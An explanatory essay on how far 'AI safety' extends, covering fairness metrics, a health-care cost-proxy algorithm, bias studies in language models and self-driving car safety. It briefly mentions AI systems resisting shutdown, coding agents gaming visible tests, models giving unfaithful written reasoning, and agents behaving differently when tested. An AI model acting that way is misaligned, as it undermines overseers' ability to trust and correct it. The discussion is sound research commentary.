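Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that everyday and catastrophic harms are continuous. A language model writes hate speech and gives instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both. They add that some imagined catastrophes are larger versions of familiar problems. For instance, people could permanently lose political power through an extreme form of the damage to democracy that researchers on social harm already study.

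The first example is a good reason to share research on training data and on controlling what models produce. But harms with the same cause can need different remedies. A chemist can usually tell whether a set of instructions would work, whereas whether an insulting word is an attack, a quotation or a joke depends on the conversation. The example is also less relevant to systems that resist being switched off, since that danger depends at least as much on which goals the training rewards as on what the training text contains.

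Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found a more general connection by studying proxy objectives mathematically. In Valenzuela and Harding's reconstruction of their argument, a person cares about several independent features of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimizing this objective will eventually make the world arbitrarily bad for that person, because it sacrifices the omitted features to improve the included ones. For example, if a city rewards a traffic system only for shorter car journeys, the system might keep cutting the time pedestrians have to cross the road.

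Hadfield-Menell then replaced the features with people, each of whom cares about a different feature. The mathematics stays the same, so anyone whose interests the objective ignores will end up worse off than before. Safety researchers use this argument to explain catastrophe, but it also supports including neglected groups. Some of the audience at Stanford doubted how well the argument applies to real systems. The conclusion may not follow if improving one feature tends to improve the others.

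Catastrophe might also build up from smaller harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which she defines as extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. In the "decisive" kind, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

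Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks through people's refrigerators and mirrors, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because people no longer know whom to believe, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with healthier institutions might have recovered from the same blackout.

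Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but economies and supply chains also recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh sees no reason to think the accumulative kind less plausible than the decisive one, and proposes computer simulations to study it.

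Even if Kasirzadeh is right, her argument supports only part of the broad definition. Much of the damage in her scenario comes from cyberattacks, engineered diseases and organized deception, and many people who hold the narrow definition already worry about the first two. Discrimination plays a small part, as one of several rights violations. She acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. Wrongly stopped disability payments would matter in her scenario only if they became common enough to weaken the state or destroy trust in it. A supporter of the narrow definition could accept her whole argument and add research on public trust to the ways of preventing catastrophe.

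Kasirzadeh's argument is more persuasive about how to assess risks. If one group of experts studies unemployment, another studies disinformation and a third studies attacks on power grids, all three may miss what happens when the problems occur together. She proposes central oversight for the most advanced systems and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. This plan still divides the work, so it suits separate fields that communicate well about as well as it suits a single field.

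The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf draws a more practical link in an article included in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society. She argues that people who can't prevent present harms such as algorithmic discrimination are badly prepared to trace and control larger ones. Her point applies even if the harms have different causes, because an authority that has never made a company correct a biased hiring program has little practice in making companies fix other problems.

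### Whether "safety" is the right word for injustice

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science* in 2023. According to Data & Society's summary, they argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not settle what accountability to demand from AI companies or how to govern a technology that might transform society. They wanted a more diverse range of people to have a say. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a note on his research group's website, Lazar describes the alternative as research that studies AI as part of larger social systems.

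Like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Lazar and Nelson want to keep the term "AI safety", but their main concern is who sets the field's goals rather than, as for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, which research belongs to it. A field could study every kind of harm and still leave a few companies to decide which harms matter. *Participation at the core* (Nerlich, 2025) describes Nelson's later proposal to apply to AI a framework from genomics for studying "ethical, legal, and social implications", with community engagement at its centre.

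Other critics doubt that safety should be the main goal. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger supported a broad idea of safety in *A shrinking path to safety*, written for the Edinburgh Futures Institute before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They recall that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average man, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. They also mention that blood-oxygen monitors often failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the pandemic. These failures concern both safety and fairness. But Vallor and Luger then ask whether readers would trade justice for safety, and cite Rousseau's remark that people can live tranquilly in dungeons too. A government might prevent much harm by watching everyone all the time, and people could still have good reasons to refuse it.

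Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, objects even to a very inclusive use of the word "safety". At the time of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats against vulnerable people. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, calls this smart politics but warns that it could turn questions about power into administrative tasks. He cites a precedent described by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from the "lawless violence" of white mobs, and Murakawa argues that this wording made lawful violence by the state look acceptable. Reformers then worked to modernize the police and make their procedures fair, and American prisons grew enormously afterwards. Chen fears that activists will likewise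 demand better audits of AI systems when they really object to the constant surveillance and the loss of workers' power that make those systems profitable.

Chen's warning rests on a precedent from one area of policy. Safety work doesn't have to end in paperwork, since engineers prefer to remove hazards by changing the design. But Chen is right that safety work has a limit, because warehouse staff may still object to being monitored even if an auditor establishes that the monitoring software makes equally few mistakes about men and women.

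Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, calls safety "necessary, but insufficient" in *AI Safety* (2024). He gives the example of a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons connected with her sex or race. If the system gives no explanation, she has no evidence for a complaint, and the employer can go on calling the system safe. His criticism applies mainly to the government programmes of 2023, which in his view hardly mentioned transparency. The broad definition counts the woman's rejection as harm whether or not anybody notices it, but researchers who rank projects by the harm they prevent will tend to overlook harm that nobody can see.

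Some ethics researchers would therefore not want to join AI safety. Silva and Oduro, who criticize the field for ignoring racism, warn against treating their results as a reason to absorb research on race into it on its existing terms. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety frames alignment "as a problem of control", while AI ethics frames it "as a problem of justice". A merged field called AI safety could easily adopt the first view, because that view is already associated with the name.

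Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with these critics more than one might expect, because their definition excludes research on legitimacy and on justice for people already harmed from AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with their advice that companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. An ethics team can ask whether the company has the right to sell a product, or what it owes to people harmed by an earlier one. If the company merged that team into one whose only purpose was to reduce harm, somebody else would have to ask those questions.

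## The border with research on algorithmic bias

Fairness researchers have proposed many measures of whether a program discriminates, and some of their best-known results show that a program usually cannot satisfy all of them at once. They have also documented a clear real-world case of a failure that alignment researchers study, in which a system optimizes a measurable stand-in for what people want.

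### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan. Let A be the applicant's group, Y the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and Ŷ the program's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is then the probability that the program approves a member of group a. Three common measures compare this group with another, group b:

- **Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
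- **Equalized odds** requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and also among those who would not: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0.
- **Calibration** requires a score S to mean the same thing in both groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds because they saw two serious flaws in demographic parity. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving equal shares of two groups, even if it chose carefully among the applicants in one and carelessly in the other. When the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a perfect program, one that approves exactly the people who would repay, whereas equalized odds always allows one.

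A simpler idea is to delete race and sex from the data. This seldom works, because a program can often infer them from other details, such as an address.

### Why a program cannot satisfy all three

Imagine that each group has 1,000 applicants. In group a, 500 would repay, and in group b, 320 would. These proportions, 50% and 32%, are the groups' base rates. The program approves 500 people in group a, of whom 400 would repay. The table shows three ways the program could treat group b.

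| | Group a | Group b, calibrated | Group b, equalized odds | Group b, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 500 | 200 | 392 | 500 |
| Of those approved, share who would repay | 80% | 80% | 65% | 44% |
| Of those refused, share who would have repaid | 20% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Of those who would repay, share approved | 80% | 50% | 80% | 69% |
| Of those who would not repay, share approved | 20% | 6% | 20% | 41% |

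Each version of the program satisfies one measure and fails the other two. With the calibrated program, 80% of the people approved in each group would repay, but a reliable applicant has an 80% chance of approval in group a and only a 50% chance in group b. Equalized odds removes that difference, but then only 65% of the approved applicants in group b would repay. To reach demographic parity, the bank has to lend to 300 more people in group b than the calibrated program would approve, and most of them would default.

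Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains part of the conflict:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who would repay. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reliable applicants whom the program refuses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unreliable applicants whom it approves. The equation follows from counting applicants. The program correctly approves a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct approval it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so if PPV is 80%, it makes one wrong approval for every four correct ones. Dividing the wrong approvals by the unreliable fraction of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

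If both groups have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%, the equation gives a false positive rate of 20% for group a but about 9% for group b. The difference comes entirely from the base rates, so better programming cannot remove it while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. It considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted property get the same average score in every group, and so do people who lack it. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the prediction is perfect. Even approximate versions require something close to one of those cases. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

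These results came out of a public dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova found that both sides' figures were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a program that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

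Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Safety engineers similarly treat whether a risk is acceptable as a social judgement. A court that uses COMPAS has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and research on that decision is only partly about reducing harm.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Better prediction eases the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but it does not help if a program predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such programs assess about 200 million people a year.

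The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same scores.

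Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, an MIT economics lecture, presents the case as a puzzle. The program does not use race, patients with identical medical histories get identical scores, and the scores are calibrated. The solution lies in what the score predicts, which is how much a patient's care will cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so the program was doing what its developers had trained it to do. It went wrong in these steps:

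1. The hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care.
2. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.
3. Need has no single measure, but insurers record every payment. The developers therefore train the program to predict cost.
4. Black patients receive less care than equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, they cost $1,801 less a year.
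5. The program learns this pattern and ranks Black patients below white patients who are no sicker.
6. The usual check is whether the program predicts cost accurately. It does, so nobody notices a problem.

Cost was a proxy objective for health needs, and it understated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". A more powerful model trained on the same target would not have fixed the bias.

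The last step resembles what happens when coding agents pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. An industry evaluation of ten such health-care programs had also used cost to judge their accuracy. The medical records served as the hidden test, which the researchers could run only because they had unusually extensive access to the program and its data.

Human oversight did little to help. Doctors saw additional information about the patients before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

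The study contains three comparisons between the original approach and a corrected one, and they measure different things:

| Comparison | Predicting cost | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of automatically selected patients, in a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Black share of the highest-risk 3%, with new programs trained to predict cost or chronic illness | 14.1% | 26.7% |
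| Excess chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same scores, in the manufacturer's national data | 48,772 | 7,758 |

The often-quoted rise to 46.5% is what would happen if the hospital already knew how ill everyone was, and no real program achieved it. The last row is better evidence that a practical remedy works. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same kind of data and training process and changed only the prediction target, to a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%.

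Later research treats the case as a standard example of "label bias", in which the outcome a model learns to predict is a distorted measure of the one people care about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and argues that giving a model more information can make the problem worse. For example, if police patrol one neighbourhood heavily, a person's address may help a program predict arrests while making it worse at predicting crime. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity that compares possible outcomes for a model to predict and picks the least biased. It needed records from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, but someone still has to think of the alternative outcomes and have data on them.

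### Where the likeness to alignment ends

The manufacturer could correct its program fairly easily because everyone involved could agree that sick patients should get help. In many cases, people disagree about what a program should aim for. Even here, the extra care was partly meant to save money. A hospital that cared only about its budget could say that the original program worked as intended, and critics would then have to object to the hospital's goal. If alignment means only that a system does what its designers intend, such a program would be aligned.

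Equalized odds and calibration, two measures of fairness, do not settle such disputes because both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of police who are more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have broken their parole. A program could predict those decisions equally well for every group and still preserve the injustice.

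The remedy may also lie outside the algorithm. Predicting illness instead of cost helps more Black patients get into the care programme, but it does not change the reasons they received less care before, which include transport problems, jobs that leave no time for appointments, and distrust of doctors. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020) that an algorithmic solution can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They suggest watching for cases where ethnic origin affects almost every piece of information that an algorithm uses. One of their examples is predictive policing, where a more accurate model would not solve many of the ethical problems.

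Neither difference separates fairness research from AI safety research well. Alignment researchers must also ask whose intentions a system should follow, which is why Anthropic's experiment with principles chosen by the public belongs to both subjects. AI safety research also includes institutional remedies, such as licensing the largest models. Fairness researchers face these questions sooner because the systems they study already make decisions about people with conflicting interests.

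The systems differ more in capability and autonomy. The health-care program read insurance claims and produced a number. It could not recognize a test, look for new ways to score well or resist a change of target. Obermeyer's team could therefore assume the scores they studied were the ones doctors saw in ordinary use. Researchers who study a capable agent cannot always assume it behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and much of their work on deception and control has no counterpart in the health-care case. Someone who defines AI safety by those problems has a reason to exclude the case from the field.

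Under the engineering definition, whether fairness research counts as safety research depends on the kind of harm, even where the statistics are the same. The health-care program plausibly had a safety fault, because patients who miss out on care may get sicker. COMPAS mainly affects people's liberty, which the definition does not cover.

### Bias as a test case for alignment methods

Companies now use language models for tasks such as screening job applicants, so fairness researchers and alignment researchers increasingly study the same systems. Both groups also have trouble judging a system by its behaviour alone. Hardt and colleagues proved that statistics on decisions, outcomes and group membership cannot always distinguish a fair process from an unfair one, because two programs can produce identical figures for different reasons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers consider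 behavioural tests insufficient for detecting deception, and that such tests are also insufficient for detecting kinds of discrimination that depend on how a system reaches its decisions. Both groups therefore have reason to examine a model's reasoning or its internal computations.

Bias is convenient for developing such methods because it is easy to produce and measure. A researcher can change only the name on a job application, and if the model's answer changes consistently, the name is the cause.

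In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used bias to test whether language models' written reasoning reveals why they give an answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 short stories about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence pointing to one of them as the answer to a question, then swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence would have changed its answer, but the models often kept to the stereotype and cited whichever details supported it, without mentioning the stereotype. In related tests, the researchers nudged the models towards wrong answers, for instance with sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks, and the explanations again left out the real influence. This is also a problem for people who hope to catch a dangerous system by reading its reasoning.

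A year later, "Sparse Feature Circuits", by Samuel Marks and colleagues, used gender bias to test a method from mechanistic interpretability. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier mostly learned to recognize gender, and on balanced data it identified the profession correctly only about 62% of the time. They then broke down the underlying language model's computations into features that a person could interpret, and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to 93% after some retraining. This required no examples of female professors or male nurses. Alignment researchers want such methods for cases where nobody can supply data that distinguish the intended behaviour from a misleading substitute.

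Both experiments used models that are now old, and the second used a very small one in an artificial task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied larger models and a more practical problem. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias from models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks asked whether the instruction would still work under more realistic conditions.

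The researchers used real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked the models whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. In this simple version, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

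With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The bias appeared in leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and in models with published weights. Where it appeared, it consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications, much as Turpin and colleagues had found two years earlier.

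Removing names was not enough to prevent the bias. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university nearby, such as Emory. The models inferred race from the college and became biased again. A college can also suggest prestige, so this test alone does not prove that race was the cause. But the researchers had derived a correction specifically for race from unrelated data, and it greatly reduced the effect.

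That correction works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, for example Black and white people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u that represents race inside the model. They also found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

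v′ = v + (b − ⟨v, u⟩)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u, which has length 1. Every candidate then sits at the same neutral point in that direction, while the rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at each layer of the model.

The correction reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. It changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a percent for some models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The directions came from short artificial texts and still worked on long, real résumés, which suggests the method found something fairly general. But the method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it without the developer's help.

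This is useful for both employers and alignment research. Karvonen and Marks point out that developers understand racial and gender bias relatively well and have worked hard to prevent it. If a few realistic details can bring it back, there may be less familiar faults that ordinary tests miss. The experiment is plainly AI safety research under the broad definition, but under the strict narrow definition that would depend on the researchers' aims.

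However, the experiment covers only part of what fairness researchers ask about hiring. It makes a model treat two nearly identical résumés alike. If discrimination has already kept one candidate out of a good school or a first job, the résumés will differ, and the correction will not make up for that. The experiment also doesn't address whether an employer should automate the decision at all.

### When safety measures cause bias

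Alignment methods can reduce bias, but safety measures can also create it. Companies use toxicity filters to find hateful or abusive text, and developers have used similar classifiers to clean training data and steer language models away from offensive output. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Some words that outsiders consider rude are ordinary or friendly among speakers of this dialect, so a filter that treats those words as offensive can silence the people it is supposed to protect.

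The cause was another proxy objective. The classifiers learned from the judgements of paid annotators, who often saw a tweet without knowing who had written it or for whom. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. As in the health-care case, part of the remedy was to improve the labels.

Albert Xu and colleagues found a related problem in 2021, when they tested several ways of making a language model less toxic. The methods succeeded by the usual measure, which is how much toxic text the model produces. But they all made the model worse at handling African American English relative to mainstream English, because they had taught it to avoid the dialect along with the abuse.

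Training a model on people's preferences among its answers, a central alignment technique, can hide a bias without removing it. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about the speaker. The models were more likely to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and to convict them or sentence them to death in imaginary trials. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models gave much more positive answers. Preference training had improved what the models said openly about race but had not removed their prejudice against the dialect, so the gap between the two grew.

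This may help explain why the hiring models studied by Karvonen and Marks favoured Black candidates. Names and well-known Black colleges are fairly obvious signs of race, and developers may have trained models to respond to such signs with particular care. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and the two studies used different models and tasks. But together the studies suggest that a developer who tests only with names could miss a bias against people who write in a dialect, or even measure a bias in the opposite direction.

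Silva and Oduro expected researchers to describe racial harm as bias even when safety measures cause it, and their review of conference papers supported this. The label affects who looks for the problem. A safety team that judges a filter by how much abuse it blocks has no reason to compare its mistakes across dialects, while a fairness researcher would make that comparison first. A company needs both kinds of work, whatever it calls them, to find out whether the filter is safe for the people who use it.

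## The border with self-driving car safety

Research on self-driving cars is about safety because cars can kill people, but it is an open question whether it belongs to AI safety research, since most of it grew out of car engineering and concerns machines that do one job. It is a central case under the engineering definition, but the narrow definition excludes it because even a terrible crash kills far fewer people than a catastrophe would.

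### How engineers judge whether a car is safe enough

Engineers begin with the operational design domain, which specifies the roads, area, speeds and conditions, such as weather, in which a car may drive itself. A company might allow its cars on mapped city streets at up to 45 miles per hour, except in heavy rain or snow. Engineers can then ignore icy mountain passes, because they are outside the domain. But the car has to detect when conditions move outside the domain, for instance when a storm arrives, and stop somewhere safe.

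Engineers working on self-driving car safety look for hazards and work out how serious each one is. ISO 26262, published in 2011 as an adaptation of IEC 61508 for cars, deals with faults, such as a sensor that stops working or a program that crashes. Engineers rate each hazardous event from 1 to 3 for the severity of the injuries, from 1 to 4 for how often cars are in that situation, and from 1 to 3 for how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else to avoid the harm. In effect, they add up the ratings, and a total of 10 leads to the strictest requirements, while a total below 7 needs only ordinary quality control. Complete brake failure in city traffic scores 10. Many hazards score lower in an ordinary car than in a driverless one because a driver can react to them.

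A self-driving car can also cause a crash when every part works as its designers intended. For example, the camera may take a clear picture of a shadow, and the software may brake for it. ISO 21448 (2022) covers failures of this kind. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Testing turns up situations they had not thought of, and they can improve the software or exclude those situations from the car's operating domain. They can never list everything they have missed, so they keep testing until new dangerous situations turn up rarely enough.

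ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a provisional document on "safety and artificial intelligence" in road vehicles, extends both standards to machine learning. A model's training data partly serves as its specification, so engineers also have to set requirements for the data, such as including enough examples of people in wheelchairs at night.

UL 4600 (2020) brings all this together in a safety case. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The company has to argue that its car is acceptably safe, support each step with evidence, and let independent assessors look for gaps. The standard sets no maximum crash rate. Waymo says its own safety case aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". A 1966 American law used similar words for the risks that vehicle standards should protect the public from.

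### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a company wants to show that its car is safe around people who cross the road at night away from a crosswalk. A much shortened safety case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car drives only on mapped streets, at up to 45 mph, and pulls over if fog shortens the range of its sensors | Tests at the edges of the domain |
| The car detects a person at least 80 metres away, and needs about 39 metres to stop | Track tests with moving dummies |
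| The car slows for anything moving towards its lane, even if the software cannot identify it | Simulations in which engineers give objects the wrong labels |
| A separate emergency brake acts if the main software does not | Tests with the main software switched off |
| The company will notice if any of this stops being true | Records of near misses, and a rule for suspending the service |

At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres if it takes half a second to react. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then adds v²/(2a) = 20²/14, or about 29 metres, to the stopping distance.

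The tests provide weaker evidence than they may seem to. If the car stops correctly in all of 3,000 staged crossings, engineers can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 (the usual rule is to divide three by the number of trials). A large fleet might meet thousands of such pedestrians every week, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be far too high. If the backup brake missed 1 in 100 pedestrians, the combined rate would fall to 1 in 100,000, but only if the two systems fail independently, which they would not if fog blinded both sets of sensors. An assessor would also ask whether dummies on a test track move like real people.

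### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

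| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
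| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so a collision was imminent |

The sensors detected her with plenty of time for the car to stop, which would have taken 2.1 seconds at full braking from about 44 mph. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along a lane, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also had no rule to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators with motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

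When the software finally predicted a collision, it did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the system could check the danger or the operator could take over. It had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the system would brake that hard only if doing so could prevent the crash altogether. Stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 27 metres, and the woman was roughly 22 metres away. The system therefore sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gentle slowdown. Immediate braking at the limit could in principle have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to under 20, though another limit, on how quickly braking could increase, would have reduced the benefit.

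The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her. Uber's system switched it off because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But people watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable, and after reviewing decades of research on people who supervise machines, the NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at this task".

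Uber had done little to deal with this problem. A few months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, although the checks had caught 18 people breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

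### How much of the crash was a machine-learning failure

Uber changed almost every part of this arrangement before it resumed testing, and the changes help to separate the causes.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| The software could not settle on a label | Machine learning | Newer software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead in a simulation |
| It discarded her earlier positions | Programming rule | It keeps them when the label changes |
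| It did not expect her to cross there | Design assumption | It treats crossing anywhere as possible |
| It delayed and limited emergency braking | Design choice | It brakes at once, even if only to soften the impact |
| The Volvo's emergency braking was off | Combination of two systems | The Volvo's system stays on |
| The operator watched her phone unnoticed | Human attention and management | Two people ride in each car, and an alarm sounds if the driver looks away |

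Only the changing labels were clearly a machine-learning failure. The braking delay was also partly due to machine learning, because Uber added it to cope with the software's false alarms. The other failures came from ordinary engineering and management. Better image recognition might have saved the woman, but so might a second operator or the Volvo's original emergency braking system.

No sensor or computer reported a fault, so checks for broken parts would not have revealed the main problems. ISO 21448 later addressed this kind of failure, in which a system works as designed but in a situation its designers had not provided for.

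Some definitions of AI safety cover only part of what went wrong in Tempe. Raji and Dobbe write that AI researchers usually worry about accidents in which a system unexpectedly departs from its designers' intent. The braking software in Tempe did exactly what its designers intended, so someone who studies only such departures would catch the wrong labels but miss the decision not to brake.

### Whether driverless cars crash less than people

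The best evidence now comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

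Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The smallest clear improvement was in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these that caused an injury, compared with an expected 169. All the figures count crashes regardless of fault.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operates, including people who are drunk or exhausted. Waymo gives more weight to the human figures from the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo partly answers this objection with a study of insurance claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 90% fewer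 injury claims even in comparison with recent car models. The study covered 25 million miles and was still under peer review when Waymo described it.

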